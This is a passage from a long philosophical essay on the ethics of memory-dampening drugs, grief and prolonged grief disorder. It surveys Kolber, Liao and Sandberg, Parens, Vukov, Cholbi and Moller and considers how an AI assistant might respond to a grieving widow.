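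Kolber would accept a fair amount of regulation. He would let the law require a prescription, and he is open to stronger laws against destroying evidence and to limits in particular settings, such as the army. Doctors might have to ask questions before prescribing, and perhaps alert the authorities if dampening a memory could put someone's life in danger. He opposes broad restrictions, such as a ban on possessing the drugs, and leaves the question of exactly how much to regulate for later.

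He also sees that a new choice can put pressure on people who don't want it. In American law, an injured person generally can't recover damages for harm they could reasonably have avoided. Most courts apply this rule even to Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse surgery on religious grounds. Courts have rarely applied it to people who refuse psychiatric treatment, but that could change if dampening became common. An accident victim who preferred to keep a painful memory might then receive less money. Insurers might also cover a pill but not months of psychotherapy. AI assistants could create similar pressure. An employer who believed a chatbot could ease a worker's grief over a weekend might expect her back on Monday.

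### The cost of waiting

In the 2011 essay, Kolber argued that caution also harms people. Gizmodo's *Why we need memory-altering drugs* quotes his warning that "excessive hand-wringing" could slow research that might spare millions of people from PTSD, and could keep help from those already disabled by terrible memories. He thought existing law covered the worst abuses, such as drugging a victim to make them forget a crime.

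Kolber wrote that some memories, such as those of rescue workers after a disaster, may have "no redeeming value". He told Gizmodo that he meant a worker who has already told the experts and the families everything he knows. Neuroskeptic objects that professional rescue workers chose their job, so their experiences may be part of who they are. He finds the argument more convincing for someone whose trauma was unexpected.

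People lose by waiting only if the treatment works, and the failed replication described earlier makes that less certain for propranolol than it seemed in 2011. But the argument is right that refusing to help also has risks, which people often overlook. If the widow asks an assistant for help at midnight and it tells her only that grief is natural, she still has to cope with her grief that night.

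### Liao and Sandberg on what memories are good for

In *The normativity of memory modification*, the ethicists Liao and Sandberg (2008) reach a conclusion similar to Kolber's, but they see more value in the memories people might give up. They discuss truthfulness, appropriate moral reactions, self-knowledge, agency and moral obligations.

*Preventing Bad Memories* (Phillips, 2008) considers truthfulness through the example of a soldier who takes propranolol before a battle. The drug weakens the emotion in his memory. He would still know what he had done, but he might come to believe, wrongly, that he had never really wanted to kill.

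In their article with Savulescu, the two give an example about moral reactions. A drunk driver hits someone, and the hospital softens the victim's memory of the crash. When the driver later asks for forgiveness, the victim might give it too easily. Liao and colleagues think that forgiving someone involves overcoming resentment, so a victim who feels none may not really be forgiving the driver.

Self-knowledge and agency are closely connected. People predict how they will act partly by remembering how they acted before. A soldier who forgot his time at war could misjudge how brave or cruel he is, and he might not find out until the next crisis.

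Liao and Sandberg nonetheless leave the decision to the individual, provided that the choice doesn't harm others, or the person "in certain ways", and that there is no *prima facie* duty to keep the memory (a duty that holds unless something more important overrides it). Their reason is that these goods are parts of a person's own well-being, and people can reasonably rank them differently. One crash victim might care most about sleeping again, while another, who campaigns against drunk driving, might want to stay angry.

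Much depends on which harms to oneself Liao and colleagues mean by "in certain ways". If losing some self-knowledge counts, their condition would rule out many of the choices it is meant to protect. They say that people should be free to use these technologies unless they harm others, but they also call "subtle self-harm" the real problem. These statements are consistent only if serious harm to oneself justifies stopping someone and subtler harm justifies a warning. An assistant could give such a warning in a sentence or two: "This may help you sleep. It may also make it harder to tell how you feel about him when he apologises."

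### Whether a new means is worse than an old one

People have long changed how they feel about the past by seeing therapists, drinking, working late, praying, or moving to a new town. *Manipulating Human Memory Through Reconsolidation* points out that psychological therapies routinely affect memories, and that people update their memories every day without trying. In *Memory-Erasing Drug Worries Are Overblown, Some Ethicists Say*, Kolber told Live Science that people see drugs as "magic potions" and mind changes to memory much less when no drug is involved. If these methods are acceptable, anyone who objects to a new one should be able to explain why it is worse.

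This argument from consistency can also lead to stricter conclusions. Drinking to forget is often disastrous, and the fact that it is common is no reason to invent something similar. Kolber uses alcohol only to show that societies tolerate risky ways of easing pain, which is enough to argue against a ban. But an assistant's position is more like a bartender's than a legislator's, and a bartender can refuse a grieving customer another whisky without wanting to outlaw whisky.

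New means might differ from old ones in speed, precision and ease.

Speed is mostly an advantage, because a person who recovers sooner suffers less. But slow methods give people time to change their minds. A woman three months into therapy may realise that she is angrier with the hospital than with herself, and no longer want the change she came for. Some choices can also be undone, and someone who moves away to escape painful memories can usually move back. Speed is a reason for caution when the result is permanent, but hardly a concern when a person only wants to calm down for the evening.

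Precision looks like another advantage. Alcohol blurs a whole evening, and researchers have warned that propranolol taken soon after an event might weaken happy memories as well as terrible ones. Burkett (2025) reports in *Memory Erasure and Forgetting Who You Are* that scientists at Tohoku University in Japan have developed a way to delete traumatic memories selectively, though so far they have tested it only on mice. If this worked in people, it would spare the memories around the painful one. It would also let someone remove only the memory that reflects badly on them, which is very hard to do by drinking or moving house.

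Ease of access may matter most with AI assistants. Someone who has to find a therapist, pay and turn up every week will probably do so only for something important. That effort also keeps out people who are poor or exhausted, but it does discourage people from treating every embarrassment. Kolber concedes that the council's worry about coping becomes more plausible if someone repeatedly dampens trivial memories, and he relies on prescriptions to prevent this. People can talk to a chatbot at any hour, night after night, without a prescription.

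Doctors already use dampening for more than the disasters Kolber wrote about. IAI's *Emotion and memory can't be safely separated* describes patients who took propranolol and then deliberately recalled a partner's betrayal. They had been diagnosed with adjustment disorder, an excessive emotional or behavioural response to a stressful event. Many people with the same heartbreak have no diagnosis, but they can still ask an assistant for relief.

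A method of removing painful emotions or memories isn't worse because it's new. A quick, precise and easy method deserves more care when its effects are permanent, when it removes something the person has reason to face, or when the person keeps using it for smaller and smaller troubles.

### The witness

Kolber imagines a bystander who is the only person to have seen a serial rapist's face. Nearly everyone would agree that the bystander should keep the memory, however upsetting, if it could help convict the rapist and protect other people. Kolber is less sure when the only witness is the victim. He thinks people might expect her to wait an hour for a police artist before taking a drug to dampen the memory. He is much more doubtful that she must wait beyond six hours if the drug would no longer work after that.

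This six-hour limit applies to drugs that act while the brain is first storing a memory. Nautilus' *If Trauma Victims Forget, What Is Lost to Society?* describes the hope of acting later, during reconsolidation. If that works, the victim could testify first and be treated afterwards. But the mother in Kolber's article waited a year and a half for her trial, which is a long time to ask someone to go without relief.

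American law already limits what witnesses may do. In 1892 a court in Maine held that getting a witness drunk to keep them out of court was obstruction of justice. Kolber considers the victim of an armed robbery who takes a drug only to ease his distress, knowing that his testimony will suffer. Some courts require only that a defendant could foresee the damage to the case, so in theory a court could convict him. Kolber thinks a prosecution is unlikely. The man might also plead medical necessity, since doctors give injured crime victims morphine even though it can interfere with their memory.

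Several measures can protect both the witness and the case. Lawyers can sometimes record testimony before treatment, although a judge must still decide whether a jury may hear it. If a treated witness describes a murder too calmly, an expert can explain why. Phillips reports a proposal by Tenenbaum and Reese that doctors warn patients the drug could make them less effective in court.

These measures assume that dampening might damage a witness's memory of the facts. If it weakens only her fear, the court loses much less. An assistant could therefore help a frightened witness with breathing exercises and sleep, and suggest that she write down what she saw and give the police a full statement. It should be much more careful about going over the crime with her and suggesting kinder interpretations before she testifies, because that could change what she remembers.

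Other people can also have an interest in whether someone keeps a painful feeling. Hurley (2022), in *Combat Trauma and the Moral Risks of Memory*, argues that soldiers who have done terrible things may need their emotional memories to make amends to those they harmed. She stresses that PTSD has no moral value and that soldiers should still get help. But if she is right, victims have a stake in what the person who hurt them can feel, since an apology from someone who feels nothing may be worth little to them. That would be hard to turn into a law, but an assistant could mention it to a man who wants to stop feeling guilty before he has apologized.

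### Relatives who share the loss

Suppose the widow has a grown-up daughter who wants to talk about her father's death every week. If the widow dampens her memories, her daughter may find her strangely calm and feel left to grieve alone.

This is a real drawback, but it doesn't give the daughter a veto. Relatives often grieve at different speeds, and a widow who remarries within a year may hurt her children, but they aren't entitled to stop her. The widow does have a reason of her own to consider her daughter. Zawadzki (2023) argues in *The Ethics of Memory Modification* that people who change their memories without regard to their social lives risk losing the ability to build and maintain an identity. The widow's story of her marriage is partly one that she and her daughter tell each other, so it makes sense for her to talk to her daughter first.

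Erasing the memory would burden the family far more. Liao and colleagues observe that evidence of a personal tragedy is usually spread among relatives, friends and the wider society. The daughter would have to hide what she knew or break the news to her mother again.

Records are different because they may not belong to the widow alone. Asking an assistant to delete her own messages from that week is largely her business. But if she asks it to delete the only copies of the family's hospital photographs, she is also deciding what her daughter can look back on, and the assistant should suggest moving them somewhere out of sight instead.

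### Children

The case for choice assumes an adult who understands what she is choosing. Parents usually consent to medical treatment for their children, and Kolber notes that they can ordinarily do so even when badly shaken by seeing the child injured. But he also describes an abuser who dampens a victim's memory to avoid prosecution, and calls the case especially dreadful when the victim is a child. An assistant can't easily tell whether a parent who wants a child to forget something is acting out of love or hiding abuse.

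Freedom of memory seems to be a reason to leave a child's memories intact, even when a loving parent wants them removed. If the widow had her nine-year-old son's memories of his father's last weeks removed, she would be deciding for the man he will become, who may badly want to know what his father was like at the end. Helping the boy with his nightmares leaves that choice open. Kolber's protection against forced dampening would mean very little if it applied only to adults.

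### What the public says it wants

People seem wary of dampening their own memories. For *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being attacked, either as soldiers on a peacekeeping mission or while walking home from a job as a restaurant manager. Their answers about whether they should receive a dampening drug varied with the role and the country. Live Science reports that one of the researchers, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, has data indicating that most people think they would refuse such a drug after a trauma. Kolber took this reluctance as a sign that people might not overuse the drugs. It led Loftus to ask whether society would ever want to make people take them, as it does with vaccines.

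A person can want to refuse a drug and still want other people to have it. The mother who lost her sons said that she didn't mean to judge how others dealt with their tragedies.

People's attitudes also depend on the method used. Furrer, Merner and colleagues, in *Public perceptions of neurotechnologies used to target mood, memory, and motor symptoms*, surveyed 1,052 people in the United States about four ways of treating brain disorders. Participants were least likely to want deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes implanted in the brain. They thought it was the riskiest of the four and would change a person the most. Because the survey was about illness, it is weak evidence of whether people would allow someone to dampen ordinary sorrow.

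*Public attitudes on the ethics of deceptively planting false memories* describes two studies in which people in the United States and Britain read about a fictional therapy that deceived patients by planting false memories to encourage healthy habits. Some were horrified, while others approved without reservation. In the first study, people who already believed that false childhood memories could be planted tended to find the therapy more acceptable. Participants might have answered differently if the therapy had been real and a relative had been about to have it.

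None of these surveys asked about relief through conversation. People who would refuse a pill because it seems drastic or unnatural might accept much the same relief from a chatbot without thinking of it as a treatment.

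## The case for treating illness and leaving ordinary sorrow alone

The third position is that disorders should be treated and normal suffering should not. People with PTSD or prolonged grief disorder should get treatment, including drugs that dampen memories if those turn out to work, while people who are sad should get company and time. *Erasing traumatic memories* distinguishes unpleasant memories, which people would rather not have but which typically don't lead to illness, from traumatic ones, which often lead to PTSD or another disorder. The widow's grief, two months after the death, counts as ordinary for now.

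Someone can hold this view without thinking that sorrow does her any good. They may only doubt that she needs treatment for it.

### Why draw a line at all

Every treatment has risks, and people have more reason to accept them when they are badly ill. Henry and colleagues list fatigue, dizziness, nausea and impotence among propranolol's common side effects. A man whose flashbacks keep him from working might accept these, but they are a lot to risk to feel better about a clumsy speech. Naltrexone, the drug that might reduce yearning for the dead, could have a worse side effect. The psychologist Maarten Eisma warns in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR: Challenges and controversies* (2023) that it will probably also make people feel less close to the living, just when they need their friends.

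A treatment's risks should be in proportion to its benefits, which is a good reason to be careful with drugs. But this argument depends on the size of the risk, and a diagnosis is only a rough guide to who should take that risk. Breathing exercises carry almost no risk, so by the same reasoning, an assistant could offer them to anyone.

Another reason is to protect experiences that nearly everyone has. Dominic Wilkinson, the ethicist who wrote the IAI essay on propranolol for heartbreak, is also a doctor in newborn intensive care, and he often wishes he had something to relieve the grief of parents whose baby has died. He still wants limits on *medicalisation*, which means treating as a medical matter what people used to regard as ordinary life or bad behaviour. One patient in the heartbreak research compared her husband's infidelity to a monster clawing out her heart. After three sessions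 the pain had faded and she could get on with her life. It is hard to wish she had gone without treatment. The worry is that people may eventually come to see heartbreak as a fault to repair and lose patience with anyone who still has it.

Phillips, who was a medical student when he wrote about these drugs, replies that once doctors can relieve a kind of suffering they usually do, even if people once thought it normal. He had treated a man who spent 90 days in hospital with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, and changed remarkably as he fought it. Phillips would still have given him a cure "in a heartbeat", as would almost anyone. But grief, unlike Guillain-Barré, has a healthy form, so by comparing them Phillips assumes the point in dispute.

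The last reason to leave ordinary sorrow alone is that drug companies could profit from medicalising it. Henry and colleagues defend propranolol against the President's Council, but they share its worry about medicalisation and think the council said too little about money. A preventive course of generic propranolol cost about $14 when they wrote, which left little profit. They imagine a company that combines it with a sedative and patents the result as "ProBenz". The company would advertise it first to victims of rape and violent crime, then to the bereaved, and eventually to people humiliated at the office. It might even suggest that every household keep some, since ProBenz would prevent trauma as well as treat it. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer calls this "diagnostic bracket creep", in which doctors widen a diagnosis because a new drug treats it.

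This example also shows a weakness in the position. The makers of ProBenz would not need to sell to healthy people if they could persuade doctors that more people were ill. Requiring a diagnosis limits marketing only when someone other than the seller decides who qualifies. A company that sells a chatbot for lonely or grieving people doesn't need a diagnosis, because it can advertise relief from sadness directly.

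### How grief became a diagnosis

Psychiatrists have argued about where to draw this line for grief through two changes to the American manual, the DSM.

The first came in 2013, when the DSM-5 dropped the bereavement exclusion. Under that rule in the previous edition, doctors were not to diagnose major depression in recently bereaved people unless the symptoms lasted more than two months or included warning signs such as suicidal thoughts or severe impairment. Doctors can now diagnose depression two weeks after a death, though according to a note in the manual they should use judgement in telling it from grief. Supporters of the change said that depression after a death looks much like depression after a divorce or the loss of a job, so there was no reason to single out bereavement. Critics such as Jerome Wakefield accepted the similarity but argued that the manual should instead have extended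 the exclusion to ordinary reactions to those losses.

The second change was a diagnosis for grief itself. Researchers had proposed one since the 1990s, under names such as "complicated grief" and "traumatic grief". It was rejected for the DSM-5 while the World Health Organization was considering it for the ICD-11 (Rosner, *Prolonged grief*, 2015). The diagnosis entered the ICD-11 in 2018 and the revised DSM in 2022. *New Criteria Can Help Clinicians Diagnose, Treat Prolonged Grief Disorder* (Psychiatric News, 2022) reports why Holly Prigerson, one of the diagnosis's main proponents, and two psychiatrists supported it. They thought it timely because COVID-19 had killed so many people, and they wanted doctors to recognise the disorder and refer patients to treatments that work.

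Eisma agrees that some bereaved people need treatment, but he doubts that anyone has shown how their grief differs in kind from normal grief. Experts have not agreed on a definition of normal grief, and two statistical tests for a separate category found only a difference in severity. Severe, lasting grief is also very common in some groups. A meta-analysis found a 49% rate of pathological grief after unnatural deaths, and in a Swedish study about a third of parents who had lost a child to cancer probably had prolonged grief disorder. Eisma concludes that diagnosing such people would label a normal response to a terrible event as a disorder.

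The high rates don't show whether such grief is a disorder, since most people who fall off a roof get hurt and we still call what they have injuries. But a broken leg is plainly damage, while a father can be in agony after his daughter's death without anything having gone wrong in him. The DSM's definition of a mental disorder requires a dysfunction in the person, and Eisma is right that great pain alone doesn't show one.

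Prigerson, Singer and Killikelly replied to the critics in 2024 with *Prolonged grief disorder: addressing misconceptions with evidence*, and then answered Eisma separately in *Misconceptions about Misconceptions*. The titles suggest they think the critics have the facts wrong. The American Psychiatric Association's special report on the diagnosis makes the factual case that clinicians can diagnose the disorder reliably and distinguish it from typical grief, depression and PTSD, and that a therapy designed for it works where treatments for depression and PTSD don't. It also rejects the charge that the diagnosis puts people at risk of stigma, and argues that the danger lies in failing to recognise the disorder. *The Lancet*'s review *Prolonged grief disorder* (2025) also finds strong research support for the diagnosis.

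The argument from treatment is the most persuasive of these. If a particular therapy helps a particular group of mourners, doctors need some way to find them. Benefiting from therapy doesn't prove that these mourners are ill, since couples therapy can help people in an unhappy marriage who have no illness. But whether they are ill may matter less than the two sides suppose. *In Defense of Disordered Grief*, a reply to a writer who saw the diagnosis as a symptom of a culture that handles grief badly, concedes that something has gone wrong in the culture and defends the diagnosis anyway. Both can be true, since employers may expect mourners back at work too soon and a few mourners may still be unable to leave the house three years later.

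The evidence on stigma gives the critics some support. In experiments in the Netherlands, Germany and Australia, people read descriptions of mourners. They attributed more negative traits to mourners with the symptoms or diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder than to those grieving in the usual way, and wanted to keep more distance from them. In surveys, severely grieving people also report more unkind treatment, so some of this must be a reaction to severe grief itself and would remain without the label.

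### One month short

Suppose a man's wife died eleven months ago. He longs for her all day, has stopped seeing his friends and can barely do his job. Under the DSM he can't be diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder until next month, although he will feel the same then, or perhaps worse. Under the ICD-11 a doctor could have diagnosed it five months ago.

Eisma's objection applies to any cut-off of this kind. Grief varies continuously in length and strength, so any limit is arbitrary, whether it is six months, twelve months or a questionnaire score. Asking whether grief disrupts someone's life helps doctors, but disruption and distress come in degrees too. According to *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM*, the American committee chose twelve months partly because of evidence that clinicians did not favour six, which helps explain why the manuals' waiting times differ.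 That choice may have been prudent, but *The Lancet*'s review puts the typical onset at six to twelve months after the death, so some people must wait for a diagnosis of a condition they already have.

The line also depends on a person's community because, under both manuals, doctors judge grief by the norms of the person's culture and religion. This sensibly stops them from treating a long mourning custom as a disease, but it also means that the same man, with the same symptoms, might be ill in one community and healthy in another.

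An arbitrary line can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 has no deep advantage over 52, but drivers need a number. Health insurers need a cutoff too, and in many countries they pay for therapy only with a diagnosis. Eisma describes the result as a choice between two evils, calling a normal response a disorder or leaving a severely distressed person without affordable care. That is a fair defence of using the line to ration therapy or restrict a risky drug. But it gives no reason to refuse the man cheap, safe help in the eleventh month, and an assistant's attention is not as scarce as a therapist's.

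### An assistant that cannot diagnose

Even researchers seldom establish that someone has prolonged grief disorder. *On the Classification and Reporting of Prolonged Grief* (Stroebe, Schut and Eisma, 2024) sets out the steps that a diagnosis requires. Medical Xpress' *Current research on prevalence of prolonged grief disorder is inadequate, says study* (2024) reports their finding that studies of how common the disorder is rely on self-reports and skip the proper procedure. Most of the published work doesn't make this clear. An assistant that gave the widow a questionnaire would also lack a proper diagnosis, and it would have less training than the researchers and only her account to go on.

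Simon and Shear's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) says that a simple rating scale can screen for the disorder, but that a clinician's evaluation should also cover depression, anxiety, PTSD, alcohol and drug use, suicide risk, and how the person is managing at work and with other people. Someone who writes "help me stop feeling this" to an AI assistant may mention none of these.

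If an assistant helped only people who are ill, it would have to guess who they are or take the user's word. If it guessed, it would turn away some people who are ill and tell some healthy mourners that they are ill. Taking the user's word would teach people to say they have PTSD before asking for help. People who are ill but have never seen a doctor about it would be the most likely to go without help.

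The line is more useful to an assistant as a reason to suggest a proper assessment. The man in his eleventh month has several of the signs and can see a grief therapist without waiting for the anniversary. The widow's pain at two months is not a sign of illness, but thoughts of suicide would be a reason to get help the same night, with or without a diagnosis. None of this settles whether the assistant may help either of them feel less.

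### Parens on how little the camps disagree about

The bioethicist Erik Parens argued in 2010 that the fight over dampening is partly a fight over words. He thinks both sides agree that reducing the emotional force of a traumatic memory is generally good when that force is out of proportion to the event, as in PTSD. He thinks they also agree that doing so is generally bad when someone has a hard but normal problem and feels about it roughly as strongly as it warrants. In the ambiguous cases between these, reasonable people with different ethical starting points may judge the same facts differently. Parens thinks they disagree less than they seem to even there, and he wants them to ask whether a particular treatment would help a particular person flourish.

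The two sides' own writings support Parens to a surprising degree. The council welcomed the drugs for people whose memories ruin their lives. Henry and colleagues, its fiercest critics, see the value of talking through ordinary grief and say their attack on drug marketing takes the council's position one step further. An essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, links Parens to the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought critics and admirers of modern life had both misunderstood the ideal of being true to oneself. The critics, for instance, mistook it for selfishness.

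Parens's version of the line also has a practical advantage, because judging proportion does not require a diagnosis. An assistant can see from the facts the widow gives that her guilt about falling asleep is out of proportion to what she did. It can help her with the guilt without deciding whether she is ill.

But Parens's summary treats illness and disproportionate emotion as the same thing, and a person can be ill even when her emotion is proportionate. A mother who saw her child murdered may be unable to work or sleep for years. She is a clear case for treatment even though her horror fits what happened. The agreement also leaves out who should decide. Kolber could accept that dampening a proportionate sorrow is usually a mistake and still insist that people are entitled to make it, and so disagree with anyone who would have doctors refuse.

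### Vukov's enduring questions

In *Enduring Questions and the Ethics of Memory Blunting*, Vukov (2017) argues that neuroethicists fall into two main camps over when memory blunting, his term for dampening memories with drugs, is permissible. He considers both positions problematic and argues that an alternative can respect what motivates each while avoiding their problems. He also claims more broadly that discoveries about the brain may not typically overturn traditional morality, and often just give people new occasions to ask old questions about what it means to be human.

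Two rules recur in this debate. One permits dampening only for illness, which comes from a decent wish to protect something valuable in ordinary sorrow, but makes the answer depend on a threshold that two manuals put six months apart. The other permits whatever an informed adult chooses, out of respect for the person in pain. Under that rule, if a man freely chooses to dampen his remorse before he has apologised, the only check is whether he understands the side effects. If both rules miss what matters, the remedy is to ask directly about the things they were meant to protect, as people could have asked anyone who drank to forget. Is the man facing what he did? Does he owe someone a response that he could no longer give? Would the widow be escaping her loss or becoming able to live with it?

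This is a sound criticism of the two rules. The broader claim is also convincing, since the council's central example of a memory drug came from a play about four hundred years old.

This alternative only partly succeeds. Both motives are easy to honour when they support the same choice, as they do for a soldier with flashbacks who wants treatment. They conflict for Liz, who wants to be rid of her reasonable resentment of the girls who bullied her. Someone has to decide whether her wish or the value of her resentment should prevail, and the old questions can't settle that alone, because thoughtful people have long disagreed about the answers. An assistant could put those questions to Liz and help her think them through. If she still wanted the resentment gone, the assistant would need another reason to help her or to decline.

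## Whether grief is a response worth keeping

Some feelings may be worth keeping simply because they are the right response to what happened. Grief is a good test of this idea, because almost nobody thinks a widow is wrong to be sad.

In *Head Case* (2010), the critic Louis Menand imagined a pill that would relieve the physical pain of bereavement, such as sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite, without weakening a person's love for the dead or memory of them. He assumed that grief lifts by itself after six months, so the pill would only bring that relief sooner. He guessed that most people would refuse it.

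Menand considered three explanations. People may believe that happiness is worthless unless they have worked for it, a view the psychiatrist Gerald Klerman called "pharmacological Calvinism". Menand found this hard to reconcile with people's admiration for those who were born fearless and never had to work at it. People may also think that grief serves a necessary purpose. Or they may not want to be someone who feels no deep sorrow when a loved one dies.

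On AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, Sean Greenberg (2010) wrote that he would take the pill without hesitation, although most of the people he had asked were reluctant. He thinks emotions consist essentially of thoughts. When people tell a friend about an injustice and want the friend to be angry, they want the friend to think that someone has wronged them, not merely to have angry feelings. He concludes that the painful feelings are not what people value in grief, and that anyone who takes aspirin for a headache should be willing to take the pill.

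The example shows that the feeling is not enough without the thought, but it doesn't show that the thought alone is enough. Someone who told a friend about a betrayal would probably be disappointed if the friend agreed quite calmly that it was unjust.

Jennifer Church, who answered the same question, thinks people might value the pain because it makes them spend longer with important thoughts. She also doubts that grief is only a thought. She sees emotions as "internalized actions", ways of holding on to impulses that a person cannot act on and working through them. The widow wants to ring her husband at lunchtime and can't. In Church's view, grief preserves that longing, and without it the widow would lose a link between what she thinks and what she does. This is a good objection to a pill that removes longing, but Menand doesn't make clear whether his would.

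### Changing the pill

Menand's pill has several features, and changing them one at a time helps to show which of them people mind.

If the pill also dulled the widow's love for her husband, people who refuse the original would refuse this version more firmly, and Greenberg would presumably join them. Some people may refuse the original because they don't believe it would leave love alone, but that is a doubt about whether such a pill could exist. It is hard to imagine waking up the day after a husband's death rested, dry-eyed and hungry, and loving him just as much.

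Suppose a treatment for grief restored only sleep and appetite. Few people would object, and some doctors already prescribe sleeping tablets to the bereaved. A widow's insomnia isn't about her husband in the way that her weeping is, so people probably want to keep the sorrow and not every symptom that comes with it.

Speed also seems to matter. One pill might relieve grief within an hour and another gradually over three months. Both kinds of relief are unearned, so anyone who thinks people should work for their happiness ought to object equally to both. If the slow pill seems better, the objection to the fast one must be about something else, perhaps that an hour leaves no time to take in what has happened.

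The same is true of the funeral. If the widow took the pill a week afterwards, she would already have wept at the grave with her daughter, but if she took it the night before, she would sit through the service feeling as she will feel in six months. Roger Crisp's *Good Grief?* discusses a more extreme case from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Helen slips a drug into her guests' wine. For the rest of the day, a man who drinks it will not shed a tear, even if he watches someone kill his brother or son. One of Crisp's readers pointed out that the drug lasts only a day, which makes it more like getting drunk. A day's rest in the middle of grief is easier to accept than a drug that stops grief from starting.

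These reactions are partly guesswork, but they suggest that people are less bothered by feeling better than by never having responded to the death at all.

Crisp is not sure that even this would be a loss. Helen might remove only the unpleasant feeling, so that Odysseus's son Telemachus could still think fondly of his missing father and go on searching for him. When another reader called grief a response to reality, Crisp asked which part of reality he would miss if he could no longer grieve. He could think only of the "appropriateness of grieving", and he wasn't convinced that this exists.

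### Cholbi on what makes grief fitting

Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when it suits its object. Fear is a fitting response to a snarling dog, which is dangerous, but not to a butterfly. In *Grief's Rationality, Backward and Forward*, Michael Cholbi (2016) argues that grief can also be fitting, and he begins by asking what grief is about.

Cholbi concludes that people grieve for their relationship with the person who died. Death changes that relationship because the dead can no longer respond. Grief is not simply about the person, since people can be sad when a stranger dies but grieve only for those they were close to. It is also not about the good things the person provided, because people grieve even for parents who gave them very little or made their lives worse.

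The philosopher Donald Gustafson argued that grief is always irrational because a grieving person believes that someone is dead and wants them not to be, and nothing could satisfy that desire. Cholbi replies that people can grieve without the desire. A Christian may believe that his wife is in heaven and not want her back. A couple may decide together to stop treating a terminal illness, and the survivor may be relieved as well as heartbroken. Also, few bereaved people are trying to bring anyone back when they sort through clothes, tell stories and visit graves.

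Cholbi compares grief with joy. New parents' joy is rational as long as it matches how good the event is, even if it achieves nothing. In the same way, grief is rational when it matches the loss, in kind as well as in amount. A widow's grief differs from a sister's, and a sudden death calls for a different response from one that the family had long expected. Grief can also be irrational, for instance if it rests on a false belief about the relationship.

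His main example, adapted from a therapist's case, is a woman called Mary. Her husband John died of bone cancer three weeks after his diagnosis. Nine months later, she still counts the days and calls his answering machine to hear his voice. She drives over an hour to his grave every day, even when winter weather makes it life-threatening. Cholbi grants that some of this is irrational, because part of her is still trying to get John back. But he thinks the amount of her grief fits what she has lost, and that counting the days fits a death that gave her so little time to say goodbye.

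He then imagines that Mary has the same beliefs about her marriage but skips the funeral, rarely thinks of John and tells her counsellor that all is well. Her desires and beliefs no longer conflict, and she is probably more comfortable. But she is not responding to what she believes she has lost.

This is a reasonable answer to Crisp. Grief can be appropriate without any mysterious extra property, if it matches what the marriage was worth to the person grieving. The match can only be rough, though, because nobody can say exactly how much grief is appropriate after fifteen years of marriage. Appropriate grief can also be dangerous. Mary risks her life on winter roads, and she has passed the six months that the ICD-11 requires for prolonged grief disorder. Someone could agree with everything Cholbi says about her and still want her to see a therapist soon.

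### Whether self-knowledge needs the pain

In *Grief: A Philosophical Guide*, Cholbi takes up the question of why a person should want a pain, even a fitting one. He argues that people grieve for those on whom their *practical identity* depended, meaning the roles and commitments by which they value themselves and decide what to do. The widow, for example, had been a wife and had planned her retirement for two. Maden (2025), in *Michael Cholbi on Grief, Identity Crisis, and What We Learn from Loss*, describes grief on this account as an active process in which people deeply re-form their identities. Grief makes them attend to the relationship they have lost, and they can learn from it what they care about and who they are now.

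Pain could help with this in two ways. It keeps a person's attention on something she would rather avoid, and it is evidence of what she has lost. The widow may discover how much she relied on her husband's judgement when she feels how much it hurts to choose a school for their son without him. If she had taken the pill on the first day, she might not have found out.

But by the fortieth night of nausea, she probably already knows what he meant to her. She might also learn it less painfully by reading his letters or talking to her sister. Pain can also lead her to false beliefs, as it did when she felt guilty for falling asleep. So self-knowledge is a good reason not to remove grief immediately, though it's a weak reason to keep all of it.

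Self-knowledge is also hard to reconcile with Cholbi's earlier argument that grief is rational mainly because of what has already happened, since self-knowledge is a benefit that comes later. A widow who grieved in order to understand herself would no longer be thinking mainly about her husband. She may be glad of what she learned from grief, but she doesn't grieve in order to learn it.

### Moller on getting over it quickly

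Most bereaved people recover sooner than they expect. In *Love and Death*, Dan Moller (2007) asks whether this is entirely good news. What he calls the Adaptive Theory implies that it is, because it holds that the best reaction to a loss is the one that best serves the interests of the person who suffers it.

Moller rejects the gloomy interpretation that people who recover quickly from grief never cared much. People also adapt to being refused a permanent university post, and even to serious spinal injuries, though they plainly cared about their careers and their health. A wife who recovers within months of her husband's death might well have risked her life for him.

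He thinks quick recovery raises two other worries. One is about how much the dead person mattered to the survivor. A baseball player matters to his team if the team struggles without him. If a widow is soon as happy as before, perhaps with a new husband, her late husband seems to have mattered mostly as a companion or lover, roles that someone else could fill.

Moller also worries that people lose sight of what has happened to them. He suggests that emotions are part of how people perceive value, which is why someone can know that a friend has died without having really taken it in. Psychopaths reason normally but seem unable to grasp that their victims matter, apparently because they lack certain emotions. If this is right, a widow who no longer feels her loss no longer fully grasps it, even though her resilience is useful.

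For readers who don't share these worries, Moller imagines the Super-resilient. They would walk through fire for their spouses, but if a spouse drops dead, they shrug and check what is on television. Most people find this disturbing, so they must think that some recoveries are too quick. The Sub-resilient, at the other extreme, feel a death as deeply after fifty years as after half an hour.

Moller claims only that ordinary resilience to loss has a drawback. He allows that it may be best overall, and he doesn't recommend more grief. Human beings seem to occupy a healthy middle between too little grief and too much, but he replies that a middle position can still have something wrong with it. For example, people favour their children over strangers, and may be right to, but they can still regret how little strangers' suffering moves them.

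The worry about importance is easier to answer, because how well people cope without someone is only one measure of how much that person mattered. A teacher who taught a child to read may have changed his life, even though he managed well without her the following year. The widow's husband may still affect how she cooks, argues and brings up their son long after she has stopped crying.

The worry about blindness is more serious, but it depends on assuming that a person who feels little has lost the emotion. Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, points out that someone can be angry with another person without feeling angry at that moment. Likewise, a widow who laughs at lunch may still be ready to weep when she hears a certain song. Raw grief can also keep her from seeing her husband clearly, if all she can picture is the hospital bed. Kahane thinks that even people in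 mourning have reason to remember what was good in the dead person's life, and that they are often mistaken to attend only to the loss.

Cholbi (2018) agrees with Moller that people have something to regret, but he treats grief as a kind of attention rather than perception. On this view they seem to have less to regret, because people can return their attention to something, and many do so on anniversaries.

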